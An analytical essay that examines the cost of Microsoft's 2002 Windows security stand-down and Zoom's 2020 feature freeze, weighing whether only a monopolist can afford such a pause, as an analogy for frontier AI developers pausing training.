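# Microsoft's 2002 security stand-down and whether competing AI developers can afford to pause

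## What Microsoft stopped in 2002, and what it cost

In February and March 2002, Microsoft stopped writing new features for Windows and had more than 8,500 engineers look for security flaws in the existing code. Bill Gates, then the company's chairman and chief software architect, called the halt a stand-down. Microsoft had planned for it to last a month, but it took about two, and Gates put the cost at more than $100 million.

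The stand-down bears on an argument about frontier AI developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete closely for customers and capital, and people disagree about whether one of them could stop for two months to deal with a safety problem without falling behind. Microsoft's example is encouraging if any well-run company could have done the same, but it applies only to monopolists if Microsoft could do it only because its customers had nowhere else to go.

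### From the worms to the halt

In the summer and autumn of 2001, two self-spreading programs, the worms Code Red and Nimda, struck Microsoft's products, and some customers began to rethink their use of its web server software, the security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). Windows XP, on sale only since October, then turned out to have an embarrassing security hole of its own. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) traces the whole initiative that followed to that hole.

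Microsoft tried the method on a smaller product first. In October 2001 the security staff of .NET, a new platform for writing and running programs, asked Howard to look at some bugs they had found. The bugs were striking enough that the group paused development, trained everybody and looked for more. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* (September 2002) that the .NET team, between one and two thousand people, spent November and December on nothing but security before shipping the product. His colleagues then drew up a similar plan for Windows, which had a team of close to nine thousand and some old code. Senior managers approved the plan in December, before the memo that made it famous.

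Bill Gates sent his Trustworthy Computing memo to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002, according to the header reproduced with the full text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* misdates it to January 2001. Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its software attractive by adding features, but that features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. When features and security conflict, he wrote, "we need to choose security". His worry was commercial. He had staked the company's strategy on .NET, and he warned that without trust people would be neither willing nor able to use it. For Windows, he promised only "similarly intensive reviews in the Windows division and throughout the company", and he did not say when they would start, how long they would last or how many people they would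 involve.

According to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, the New York Times reported two days later that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February.

In the last week of January, about four instructors, including Howard, trained everyone who contributed to Windows, 8,500 people in all. The trainees filled a conference room with some 950 seats ten times. On 1 February, everyone stopped their regular work. Galli (2002) wrote in *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* that more than 70 teams had come off software development.

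Program managers reviewed their specifications, developers their code, and testers their test plans (Cherry, 2002, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*). They began with threat models. To build one, a team lists what an attacker might want from a component, how the attacker could get in, and what harm could follow, then checks that the software addresses each entry. Gates wrote in *Gates Memo*, a January 2003 e-mail to customers, partners and employees, that half of all the bugs identified in the push had come from threat analysis.

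Engineers then reviewed the code, using a database to make sure that an individual developer signed off every file in Windows. Testers attacked the product in the laboratory. Engineers also looked for ways to shrink the attack surface, meaning the parts of the software that an outsider can reach. In one change, Windows began searching for program libraries in the system folder before the user's working folder. The earlier order had let an attacker run hostile code by planting a file with the right name in the working folder. The engineers gave top priority to the sample code that Microsoft supplies to outside programmers. This code does not run as part of Windows, but many programmers copy it into their own products with as few changes as possible.

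By the end of March, Microsoft's developers had made a number of design changes and had found and begun to fix a number of flaws. Lipner said they then went back to work and carried out the changes within the normal development cycle. By his account, the stand-down was mainly spent finding problems, so any estimate of its cost will leave out much of the work of fixing them.

Accounts of how long the stand-down lasted differ by a few weeks. In July 2002 Gates wrote that the company had estimated 30 days and had taken nearly twice that. Howard and Lipner (2003), in *Inside the Windows security push*, give two months. A general manager whom Microsoft (2003) interviewed for its press site said "more than two months", and Gates gave ten weeks in an e-mail of January 2003. Thurrott gives ten to twelve weeks and says that work on service packs for Windows XP and Windows 2000 stopped as well. Most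 of the difference depends on what is counted. From 1 February to the end of March is eight and a half weeks, and including the week of training makes it nine and a half, which is close to Gates's ten. Only Thurrott's upper figure is hard to explain this way. The halt clearly took about twice the month Microsoft had planned, although the company had rehearsed the method on another product a few weeks earlier.

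The Windows stand-down was the largest of several. Lipner complained that the press had missed the others, in which the teams for Visual Studio .NET, SQL Server, Exchange Server, Commerce Server and Office each stopped development for one to two months, at different times between March and June or July. A later eWeek timeline of Microsoft's security work also shows SQL Server, Exchange and Office finishing their pushes between May and July. Because the stoppages were staggered, Microsoft never stopped work on all of its products at once.

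### What kind of pause it was

The cost of a pause depends on what it takes away from customers. In a withdrawal, a company takes a product already in use off the market, which cuts into current sales. In a release delay, it holds back a finished or nearly finished product, which cuts into sales it was about to make. In a training pause, it stops training new AI models but keeps selling its existing ones. A short training pause may not reduce sales at first, though it delays the next model.

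The stand-down was closest to a training pause, since Microsoft stopped feature work but kept selling Windows and withdrew nothing. In the management discussion of its annual report, Microsoft (2002) reported revenue of $9.30 billion from the desktop versions of Windows for the fiscal year to June 2002, which included the whole stand-down, up from $8.04 billion the year before. Revenue from the server versions rose by 10 percent. Much of the money came from computer makers, who installed Windows on their machines before selling them, and someone buying a new PC in March 2002 would have noticed no difference. The stand-down was at least one reason for a later release delay. Windows .NET Server, the version then in development, reached customers only in April 2003, as Windows Server 2003.

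The 2002 stand-down is an imperfect analogy for a training pause. Microsoft's engineers spent the two months doing useful work on the same computers. A frontier developer that halts training can also redeploy its staff, but it may leave a great deal of expensive equipment underused.

### The word "only"

The disputed claim is that Microsoft could do all this *only* because it had a near-monopoly, meaning a market share so large and well protected that customers had no practical alternative. American courts had by then found that Microsoft held monopoly power in operating systems for personal computers, so the dispute is over whether it needed that power to stop. Few would deny that a near-monopoly makes a pause more comfortable. But the claim implies that, even with the same engineers, security problem and bank balance, a company whose customers were free to leave could not have stopped for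 two months. Showing that Microsoft paused comfortably does not prove this, and a single such company that stopped and survived would refute it.

Microsoft's near-monopoly might have helped in two ways, and people who claim it helped may mean either. It might have kept customers from leaving during the pause, or it might have earned, over the preceding years, the money that paid for the pause. An AI developer can have a great deal of money from investors without having any particular hold on its customers.

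To see where each would enter, it helps to split the cost of a pause, C, into four parts:

C = W + R + K + F

W is the labour and idle equipment the company pays for during the pause. R is the revenue the pause postpones. K is the number of customers who leave, multiplied by the profit each would have brought. F is the extra cost of financing if worried lenders and investors ask for better terms. Market power mainly affects K, and it affects F through K because investors worry less about a company whose customers cannot leave. It has no direct effect on W.

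A company can afford a pause if its reserves cover C. The pause is worthwhile to the company if C is less than B, the expected loss it avoids by pausing. Postponed revenue counts in full when judging whether the company can afford the pause, because wages fall due whether or not customers have paid yet. When judging whether the pause is worthwhile, only the revenue that never arrives counts as a loss, plus any cost of waiting.

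A company can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may have enough money for a pause that isn't worth the cost, or run out of money halfway through one that would have paid for itself. Managers act on what they believe C and B to be, and B includes only the losses that fall on the company. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* put the damage from Code Red at more than $1 billion, and presumably the owners of the infected machines bore most of that. A pause can therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the company that makes it.

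### What the stand-down cost Microsoft

In a letter to customers on 18 July 2002, Gates wrote that the development work of more than 8,500 engineers had been put on hold and that the stand-down had cost more than $100 million. CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report* (2002) quotes the main passage. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) instead describes the sum as six months of spending on security, most of it due to the halt. If Fisher was right, the halt cost somewhat less than $100 million.

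Six months later, in an e-mail of January 2003, Gates wrote that Microsoft had invested more than $200 million in the security of Windows during 2002 and spent "significantly more" on its other products. The whole programme, which Microsoft called Trustworthy Computing, therefore cost well over $200 million, but he gave no total. Redmond Channel Partner mistook the $200 million for the cost of the whole programme so far, and calculated that it was about 4 percent of Microsoft's research and development spending. The stand-down accounts for the first $100 million or so of the $200 million. Eight days before Gates's e-mail, Microsoft's chief security strategist still put the Windows division's spending at more than $100 million, probably because he was repeating the figure from July.

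The $100 million figure for W seems suspiciously low. Spread over 8,500 engineers for two months, or 17,000 engineer-months, it comes to about $5,900 per engineer per month. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2002* (2002), its report to the stock market regulator, the company spent $4.31 billion on research and development and employed 20,800 people in it. That is about $17,300 per person per month, nearly three times as much.

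The reasons for the gap have to be inferred. Gates wrote "more than", so $100 million is a minimum. He may have counted pay but left out offices, computers and benefits, or counted only the additional cost. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that by "historical accident" the push fell when the product was complete and due for testing, so some of the two months' work would have taken place without a stand-down. The other figure errs on the high side, because research and development spending also covers things other than the upkeep of engineers, such as outside developers and the translation of products into other languages. Both figures leave out share options, which were a large part of software engineers' earnings in those years. A note in the accounts of Microsoft (2002) shows that the company did not charge the fair value of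 options to its reported expenses.

At $17,300 a month, W would be about $290 million. A range of $100 million to $290 million seems fair, before options. Both figures are small relative to Microsoft's accounts. The table compares them with figures from the financial highlights of Microsoft's annual report (Microsoft, 2002) and the cash flow from its management discussion. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

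| Year to June 2002 | Amount | $100 million as a share | $290 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.37 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Operating income | $11.91 billion | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Net income | $7.83 billion | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Cash flow from operations | $14.51 billion | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Cash and short-term investments (at year end) | $38.65 billion | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Microsoft took in $100 million about every 31 hours. In the same year it charged roughly $660 million against its profits for consumer class-action lawsuits, more than twice the higher estimate of what the stand-down cost. Gates's letter went out on the day Microsoft announced quarterly net income of $1.53 billion (Microsoft, 2002). Fisher, who had seen both announcements, called the expense of the stand-down "hardly ruinous".

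F was zero or very near it, because the company had no material long-term debt and did not need outside funding. In its report for the quarter in which the stand-down took place, Microsoft (2002) listed $38.69 billion in cash and short-term investments on 31 March, about $7.1 billion more than nine months earlier. That was an average increase of about $790 million a month, nearly eight times Gates's figure.

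R and K are much harder to estimate. Microsoft warned shareholders in its annual report that significant delays to new products could hurt revenue, but such warnings are written in general terms. An extreme case gives an upper limit for the server business, where the delay occurred. Microsoft's enterprise software and services, which included the server versions of Windows and much else, brought in $5.11 billion that year. If all of those customers had stopped paying for twelve months, the company's cash in hand would have covered the lost revenue seven times over.

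Microsoft could clearly afford the stand-down, but that does not refute the monopoly claim. Desktop Windows, Office and other desktop applications supplied two-thirds of Microsoft's revenue, so a defender of the claim can accept that the company had enough money and reply that a near-monopoly had earned it.

Whether the stand-down was worthwhile depends on B, for which there are opinions but no figure. If W, at the higher estimate, were the whole cost, the stand-down would have paid for itself by saving about 3 percent of one year's revenue from desktop Windows, a small share if the alternative was another year of worms. Julie Giera, an analyst at Giga Information Group, said in E-Commerce Times' *Gates* that the potential damage to Microsoft's market and brand was "tremendously large". Lipner and Howard wrote that in the company's experience the benefits of more secure software, such as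 fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweigh the costs. But they helped run the push, and they were writing about the permanent process that grew out of it, which costs less than stopping everyone at once.

The early results were mixed. *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (Swoyer, 2003) reports that Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, up from 60 in 2001. Russ Cooper, an independent security watcher, told Swoyer that the year had nevertheless been very quiet, with no worm on the scale of Code Red, and that bulletins are a poor measure because they omit flaws Microsoft fixed without announcing them. Then, in late January 2003, the worm SQL Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 systems through a flaw in SQL Server 2000 that Microsoft had published a patch for six months before. The engineers had spent their stand-downs mostly on unreleased products,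 and many customers would keep running the old ones for years. Microsoft had incurred W in two months, but the losses it hoped to avoid would shrink only as fast as its customers moved to the new versions.

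## How far the Windows monopoly protected Microsoft

Whether customers would wait for the new versions depended on what else they could buy. PC users had almost no other choice, for reasons American courts had recently explained. But the stand-down delayed a server system, a version of Windows for the machines that store a company's files or send out web pages. Server buyers could choose among several rival systems, some of them free.

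### Why PC users could not leave

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the federal government and a group of states accused the company of monopolising the market for PC operating systems. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case between October 1998 and June 1999. The *Court's Findings of Fact* gives three grounds for concluding that Microsoft held monopoly power. First, its share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90 percent in every year of the decade, and at least 95 percent for the last couple of years. Even if Apple's computers were counted, its share would have been well above 80 percent. Second, a high barrier kept newcomers out of the market. Third, largely because of that barrier, customers had no commercially viable alternative.

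Jackson called the barrier the applications barrier to entry. People choose an operating system for the programs that run on it, including programs they may only want later. Programmers spend a great deal on writing a program and almost nothing on each further copy, so they write first for the system with the most users. Adapting the program to a second system takes more time and money, and often isn't worth it. A new operating system therefore has to attract users and programmers at once, because each group follows the other. Any one programmer would do well on the new system if enough others joined, but few will go first, and paying them all to write for it would cost its maker far more than it could hope to earn.

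IBM had tried to compete with Windows. It launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars courting programmers and copying part of the Windows interfaces. At its peak, OS/2 ran about 2,500 applications and had 10 percent of the market. IBM stopped trying to win programmers over in 1996. Apple's system had more than 12,000 applications, and Windows had over 70,000.

A buyer who doesn't know what programs he will need in three years is safest with the system that most programmers write for, even if he ends up using only ten. The exact number of programs therefore hardly matters, although Microsoft objected on appeal that nobody uses more than a small fraction of 70,000, and the Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry* criticises the judge for relying on that figure.

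PC makers tied customers in further, because they competed too hard with one another to risk offering a machine that buyers didn't want. In 1995, when IBM still hoped that OS/2 would rival Windows, it calculated that its PC business would lose 70 to 90 percent of its sales volume if it shipped machines without Windows 95. The licence did not allow a buyer to move Windows from an old PC to a new one, so every new PC meant another sale. Microsoft's desktop revenue therefore depended mainly on PC sales, and much less on how recently the company had finished a new version of Windows.

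Jackson found that Microsoft could significantly restrict its investment in innovation and still not face a viable alternative for several years. The 2002 stand-down stopped work on new features for only two months. He also recognized that Microsoft kept investing because better software would sell more PCs and keep competitors away for longer.

On 28 June 2001 the D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court, upheld the finding of monopoly power in its entirety and said that the barrier to entry protects a dominant operating system "irrespective of quality". Poor security, such as the flaw that the Code Red worm began exploiting the following month, is a form of poor quality. If the barrier kept customers in regardless, Microsoft risked losing few of them by pausing, but also few by leaving its code as it was. The monopoly made a pause less damaging by reducing K, the loss from departing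 customers, but it also gave Microsoft less reason to pause by reducing B, the loss that a pause would avoid.

The desktop figures for 2002 are consistent with the court's findings. Windows took 93.8 percent of new desktop shipments that year, up from 93.2 percent, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Bekker (2003) reported in *IDC*. In the quarter after the stand-down, Microsoft's revenue from desktop operating systems was 16 percent higher than a year earlier, according to CRN's *Microsoft Revenue Boosted By XP*. If any PC users left Windows because of the stand-down, they were too few to show in these figures.

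### Servers, where customers had a choice

This evidence leaves open how well Microsoft was protected in the server market, because Jackson treated server operating systems as a separate product. He noted that most of the 10 to 15 million users of Linux, a free operating system, ran it on servers rather than PCs. Microsoft also competed with Unix, an older family of systems sold by companies such as Sun and IBM. The applications barrier was probably lower for servers, since a machine that only sends out web pages needs few programs.

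The stand-down affected this business because the code that Microsoft stopped writing in February 2002 was for Windows .NET Server, as Cherry reported at the time. Microsoft had first planned to ship it with Windows XP in October 2001, according to Computerworld's *Allchin updates timelines for future Windows releases* (2002), and then in the first half of 2002. On 28 February, four weeks into the stand-down, Microsoft postponed the release to the second half of the year and gave the security work as one of the reasons. In August it moved the date to the first quarter of 2003, and in November to April, which CRN's *Windows.Net Server 2003 Pushed Back To April* counted as the third delay. Microsoft launched the product on 24 April 2003, a year and a half after XP.

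Only part of that year and a half was due to the stand-down. Galli reported that in November 2001 Microsoft expected to finish the code towards the end of the first half of 2002. That was the last date set before the halt, and Microsoft's final plan was to send the code to manufacturing about nine months later, in March 2003. The halt itself took two months, and engineers then needed time to fix what they had found. According to Redmond Magazine's *Windows Server 2003 Delayed* (2002), the security work was at first supposed to delay the product only to the end of 2002. Tom Bittman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner who had just visited Microsoft's campus, told IT World Canada that the company's struggles with the design of .NET had also contributed to the delay. Rob Enderle of Giga Information Group thought the antitrust case might have played a part as well. The stand-down probably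 caused between two and nine months of the delay. It also held up a test version of SQL Server, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*.

In September 2001, Gartner recommended that companies hit by both the Code Red and Nimda worms "immediately investigate alternatives" to IIS, Microsoft's web server software (quoted in Bekker 2001, *Gartner*). John Pescatore, who wrote the advice, suggested moving to Apache, which is free, or to iPlanet, from Sun and Netscape. He expected further attacks until Microsoft released a completely rewritten and publicly tested IIS, which he did not expect before the end of 2002. Microsoft delivered the rewritten version, IIS 6.0, as part of Windows Server 2003, so the stand-down delayed the product that Gartner's clients needed if they were to stay.

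#### What happened to web servers

Few sites left IIS at first. Netcraft, a British company that surveys the world's web sites every month, found IIS on 30 percent of active sites in September 2001, slightly more than before. MCP Magazine's *Netcraft* (2001) reported this as proof that no mass migration had happened. In the survey published at the end of October, Netcraft (2001) recorded a fall of two percentage points, but traced it mainly to Homestead, a large provider of free web pages that had cut off many of its users. Netcraft had also seen a marked improvement in the security of shopping sites that ran IIS, because Code Red had frightened their owners into installing Microsoft's patches rather than replacing IIS.

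Microsoft did lose ground over the next two years. The table gives shares of active sites from Netcraft's 2001 and 2003 surveys. Active sites exclude most addresses that are registered but unused.

| Netcraft survey | Microsoft's share | Apache's share | Sites on Microsoft | Sites on Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 28.5% | 61.4% | 3.6 million | 7.8 million |
| December 2001 | 26.6% | 63.3% | 3.6 million | 8.6 million |
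| December 2003 | 22.9% | 69.1% | 4.9 million | 14.8 million |

The number of active sites on Microsoft's software still grew by 35 percent between October 2001 and December 2003, while the number on Apache grew by 90 percent. Most of Microsoft's loss of share was therefore among new sites, whose owners had no old system to abandon. These counts don't separate the effect of the stand-down from the effects of the earlier worms or Apache's price.

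Counts of all sites, used or not, are a worse guide because a handful of large companies can move Microsoft's share by several points in a month. On that measure, its share jumped to 34 percent in March 2002, in the middle of the stand-down. Redmond Channel Partner's *IIS Gains in Monthly Netcraft Survey* (2002) attributes the jump to two domain registrars that had moved their unused addresses to Windows. By December 2003 the share was 20.9 percent, according to figures InternetNews printed.

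#### What happened to server sales

Microsoft gained share in the wider server market, where it made its money. IDC estimated each system's share of new paid server licences. The figures below come from Bekker's *IDC* (2002), his report a year later on the revised figures, and Foley's *Windows And Linux Gain Ground* (2003). NetWare was Novell's server system.

| Year | Windows | Linux | Unix | NetWare |
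|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 42% | | | |
| 2001, first estimate | 49% | 25.7% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| 2001, revised | 50.5% | 22.4% | | |
| 2002 | 55.1% | 23.1% | 11% | 9.9% |

Windows' share of server sales rose almost five points in the year of the stand-down, while Linux's rose less than one. The Register's *Windows, Linux gain in server sales, but what about 'free'?* (2003) pointed out that such counts include only paid licences, and many people run Linux without paying for one. Linux's true share was therefore higher, and it may have been growing faster.

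IDC's figures for spending on server hardware avoid part of this problem, because a server costs money whatever system it runs. In the last quarter of 2003, sales of Windows servers rose 16.1 percent to $3.9 billion, or 31.7 percent of the market (Redmond Channel Partner, *IDC*, 2004). Tech Monitor reported that sales of Unix servers rose less than 1 percent to $5.1 billion, while those of Linux servers rose 63.1 percent. By the third quarter of 2004, Windows had nearly caught up with Unix, with sales of $3.9 billion against $4.0 billion (Bekker, *IDC*, 2004), and it moved ahead for 2005 as a whole (Sinkevicius, *Windows Server in 1st place in World Wide Server Market*, 2006). Linux grew faster than Windows throughout, but both were taking customers mainly from Unix.

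Microsoft's own accounts are less clear for the year of the stand-down. Its internal figures for enterprise software and services show growth of 21 percent in the year to June 2001 and only 6 percent in the year to June 2002. The second year included a recession, two worms and the stand-down, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the slowdown. Growth recovered before the delayed product, Windows Server 2003, was released. From January to March 2003, server revenue was 21 percent higher than in the same months of 2002, when the stand-down took place. Microsoft (2003) attributed the growth in Windows 2000 Server to customers who were replacing Unix machines with cheaper ones built on Intel chips. *Business Software Drives Microsoft's Gains* (Bekker, 2003) reports that revenue from Windows servers rose 24 percent in the next quarter, which included the launch of Windows Server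 2003.

The two growth rates cover slightly different products, but they allow a rough estimate of R, the revenue that the pause postponed. If the launch added three percentage points of growth and the stand-down caused the full nine months of delay, then R was about $120 million in a business of about $5.2 billion a year. That is close to Gates's figure for the cost of the stand-down itself. The estimate may be too low, because companies adopt new server systems slowly and a launch quarter includes only the first sales. But R would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

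#### Why the delay cost so little

The main reason seems to be that customers who wanted a Windows server could buy the old one. Bittman advised clients who were ready to install within three or four months to use Windows 2000 rather than wait. Microsoft earned roughly as much from a sale of Windows 2000 as it would have from a sale of its successor.

Few customers were impatient for the successor to Windows 2000. Microsoft estimated from IDC's numbers that 30 to 40 percent of its server customers still used the even older Windows NT 4. Companies had cut their technology budgets, and the firms that installed Microsoft's software for them told CRN that the last delay was a nonevent. Dan Kusnetzky of IDC suspected that many managers would "breathe a sigh of relief". Enderle, however, thought the delays were holding back the server market and that Linux "may be looking better and better to many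 as a result".

Leaving was also expensive for customers. When IT World Canada (2001) asked about Gartner's advice, Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Hurwitz Group, said companies had invested too much in their software to switch easily. One IIS user planned to run Linux on his second server but was keeping the first. Any supplier whose customers have built their own programs on its product benefits from such switching costs, even without a monopoly.

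An earlier delay had a similar effect. In 1998 and 1999, while the industry waited for Windows 2000, Microsoft's share of server shipments stayed at 37 percent. It rose to 41 percent in the year of the release and to about 50 percent the year after. The wait had slowed Microsoft's growth somewhat, but its existing customers had stayed.

The server market is an imperfect test, because the desktop monopoly may have helped Microsoft there too. A company whose staff all use Windows PCs has a reason to prefer servers that work smoothly with them. European antitrust regulators were then accusing Microsoft of using its desktop monopoly to sell server systems, and in March 2004 the European Commission ruled against it. Microsoft, with its 55 percent share, was also more than an ordinary competitor in servers. IDC calls a supplier dominant if it has more than half the market or more than twice the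 share of the next competitor, and Microsoft met both conditions.

But dominance in that sense is much weaker than what Jackson found on the desktop. Server customers could leave, and the growth of Linux and Apache shows that some did, or chose a competitor from the start. After two worms and a public recommendation to switch, Microsoft delayed its main server product by several months and still gained share. Its hold on PC users cannot be the whole reason so few server customers left. That counts against the claim that only a monopolist could have stopped, but doesn't refute it, because Microsoft still had desktop profits to support it.

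### Five years without a new Windows

Microsoft's desktop business soon had a much longer delay, which shows how much delay the monopoly let it withstand. The company had planned to release XP's successor, code-named Longhorn, in 2003, but in April 2002 Jim Allchin, who ran the Windows business, said it would come later. One reason was the server delay, since Longhorn had to follow Windows .NET Server, as Redmond Magazine's *Windows NET Server Delays Complicate Longhorn Schedule* (2002) explains. Another was Microsoft's decision to turn Longhorn from a minor release into a major one. Enderle moved his forecast to the second half of 2004 and complained in Computerworld that this was a long time to wait.

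He was more than two years too early. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, spread through a flaw in Windows XP and Windows 2000, and Microsoft moved many developers from Longhorn to Service Pack 2, a free security update for XP that came out in August 2004. That same month Microsoft abandoned much of its Longhorn code and started again from the code of Windows Server 2003, which had been through the stand-down. It renamed the product Windows Vista and released it to businesses in November 2006, more than five years after XP, and to the public in January 2007.

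A company in close competition would expect to lose many customers over such a gap. Microsoft's revenue from desktop Windows rose every year, from a little over $10 billion in the year to June 2003 to about $13 billion in the year to June 2006, the last full year before Vista. People kept buying PCs, which came with XP. The Internet Explorer browser, the one part of Windows that users could easily replace, did lose users in those years.

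The monopoly explanation is most convincing for the five-year gap between XP and Vista. Free updates and growing PC sales helped, but they probably wouldn't have sustained a supplier for that long if its customers could have bought an equivalent product. The stand-down relied very little on this protection, because it lasted only two months, about one-thirtieth of the gap. Even if a firm needs a monopoly to go five years without a new version of its main product, it may not need one to go two months longer than planned.

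### Other reasons why the pause was cheap

Several things besides the monopoly could explain why Microsoft paused development so comfortably in 2002. They differ in how much of the cost they account for and in whether another company could have them.

Windows XP had been on sale for three months when the stand-down began. Its sales were rising, and nobody expected another desktop version before 2003, so the pause postponed almost no desktop revenue. This explains a good deal of why the pause did so little harm, and it has nothing to do with monopoly. Any company that releases products in cycles has less to lose by pausing just after a release than just before one, but it can plan around this only if it is free to choose when to pause. Microsoft was not entirely free, because the worms and the hole in XP set the timing. The timing was bad for its server business. Redmond Channel Partner noted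 that the halt came two years into the development of Windows .NET Server, and the product was close to release. Microsoft's luck with XP therefore cannot explain why the server delay did so little harm.

The slump in technology spending explains more of that. Customers who have no budget for a new system don't mind if it is late. A slump also protects companies without a monopoly, but no company can arrange one. The same months of delay might have hurt Microsoft much more in 1999, when the market was growing.

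Gates's authority is a different kind of explanation, because a founder's authority affects whether a company will pause, not how much it loses by pausing. No head of a product team was likely to argue with the company's founder. But his influence is easy to overstate, since other people had designed the plan, tried it on .NET and approved it for Windows before he wrote his memo. Such authority also doesn't require a monopoly, as many founders control companies that have plenty of competition.

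Multi-year licences gave Microsoft a steady income. Microsoft was moving its business customers to a new scheme, Licensing 6.0, under which companies paid for software and upgrades over several years. It records what customers have paid or owe for future periods as unearned revenue. Microsoft's *Notes to Financial Statements* show that unearned revenue from volume licences rose from $1.9 billion in June 2001 to $4.2 billion in June 2002, and Microsoft reported $5.5 billion a year later. A customer who had signed such a contract would go on paying whether the next server system came in 2002 or in 2003. This reduces R and postpones K until the contract runs out.

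Any company that sells subscriptions has some of this protection, but Microsoft probably had more than most because of its market power. Customers disliked Licensing 6.0, yet Al Gillen of IDC credited it with much of the growth in Windows revenue in 2002. A supplier with strong competitors would have found it harder to impose an unpopular contract. It still hurt Microsoft somewhat, since customers in an IDC survey named Microsoft's licensing as their third most important reason for choosing Linux. The contracts also created an obligation, because customers had paid for upgrade rights. Those who signed for three years in 2002 reached the end of the term before Vista appeared, and had good reason to question the value of those rights.

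Microsoft also had far more cash than it needed, but that doesn't show how much another company would need. If it had stopped all its research and development for two months, and not only the work on Windows, the staff and equipment would have cost about $720 million, based on its accounts for the year to June 2002. This is 2.5 percent of that year's revenue and 6 percent of its operating income. Microsoft would have paid nearly all of it anyway, because the engineers were on the payroll whether or not they stopped. A company that spends the same share of its revenue on development, but keeps only a tenth of its revenue as operating profit, would spend the equivalent of a quarter of a year's operating profit on two months of work that added no features, which its managers would find painful but the company could bear.

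The monopoly profits matter more if sales fall. In the year to June 2002, Microsoft kept 42 percent of its revenue as operating income, so with its costs unchanged it could have lost two-fifths of its sales before making an operating loss. The company with the 10 percent margin could have lost only a tenth. Investors or savings could cover its losses for a time, but its managers would have to be much surer than Gates was that customers would wait. Microsoft never needed its larger margin, because its revenue rose during the year of the stand-down and rose again, by $3.8 billion, the year after.

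## Companies that stopped feature work without a monopoly

Zoom, the video-calling company, had a much smaller profit margin than Microsoft when it stopped feature work in April 2020. Its operating profit was 7 percent of revenue that quarter and about 1 percent a year earlier. Its rivals included Microsoft, Google and Cisco, all much richer, and users could switch to another program in a few minutes. If only a monopolist can afford to stop feature work, stopping should have hurt Zoom badly.

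### Zoom's 90-day freeze

Zoom had built its product for large organisations with their own IT staff. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices and schools, many other people began using it too. Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, wrote in an open message on 1 April 2020 that daily meeting participants had risen from a maximum of about 10 million in December to more than 200 million in March. Strangers were breaking into meetings to harass people, which became known as Zoombombing, and security researchers were finding flaws in the software. New York's attorney general had written to the company on 30 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2020).

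Yuan apologised and announced a 90-day programme. His first promise, printed in BetaNews, was to freeze features immediately and move all engineering resources to "our biggest trust, safety, and privacy issues".

On 1 July, Zoom (2020) reported that it had frozen every feature unrelated to privacy, safety or security, and had released more than 100 features related to them. Three outside firms had tested the whole platform for weaknesses. The company had also set up a single database for reported flaws and a council of 36 security chiefs from other organisations. Yuan had promised a report on requests for users' data, but after 90 days Zoom had only a framework for one. This is all Zoom's own account, and a count of features is a poor measure of how much safer the product became.

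The freeze doesn't seem to have delayed other products for long. In its filing for the quarter that ended on 31 July, a month after the freeze, Zoom listed new features for meetings and phone calls, a product for home offices, and the expansion of its phone service to 25 more countries.

#### Who left, and what rivals did

Many organisations banned Zoom, including Google, SpaceX, NASA and Taiwan's government agencies (TechRepublic, *Who has banned Zoom?*). But many of these bans cost Zoom little revenue. *Zoom backlash intensifies as companies from Daimler to BofA institute bans* (Wu, Savov and Nguyen, 2020) reported that Daimler had never been a corporate customer, that Ericsson and the chip maker NXP already used Microsoft Teams, and that Bank of America had other tools for its internal meetings. Google told its employees to use its own product, Duo.

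New York City's schools were a more serious loss. In early April the education department banned Zoom and told schools to move to Teams as quickly as possible (Lieberman, 2020, *New York City Schools Ban Zoom as Privacy Concerns Mount*). A month later it let them return, under an agreement that gave them a version of Zoom that met the city's terms (Lieberman, 2020, *Zoom Unveils New Privacy and Security Features to Address Hacking Issues*). Singapore also lifted a ban on Zoom in schools after putting safeguards in place. Germany's foreign ministry restricted Zoom but could not ban it entirely because so many of its international partners used it, according to 9to5Mac. Zoom's popularity therefore gave it some protection, though far less than Windows had.

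Zoom's rivals moved quickly during the freeze. On 29 April, four weeks in, Google announced that it would make Meet free to anyone with an e-mail address, on terms set out in Google Cloud's *Google Meet Premium Video Conferencing Free for Everyone, Everywhere* (2020). Meet already had 100 million daily users, according to BusinessLIVE's *Zoom, Hangout, Skype or Meet?* (2020), and Skype and Facebook's Messenger had added video features that month. Cisco, which sells Webex, a rival service, encouraged its staff and partners to ask questions about Zoom's security.

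Zoom kept growing anyway. By 22 April it was counting more than 300 million daily participants. ITPro's *Zoom quietly corrects misleading claims of over 300 million daily users* explains that Zoom first called them users and had to correct itself, because a person who attends four meetings in a day counts four times. Despite the bans on Zoom, its shares reached a record $168.24 that month, according to Firstpost's *Zoom announces 300 million daily meeting participants despite growing ban list* (2020).

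Zoom's revenue in the quarter when the freeze began was well over twice that of the same quarter in 2019 (Zoom, 2020). In the next quarter, which included the other two months of the freeze, revenue was more than four times that of a year before (Zoom, 2020). It was still growing in the quarter to April 2021 (Zoom, 2021).

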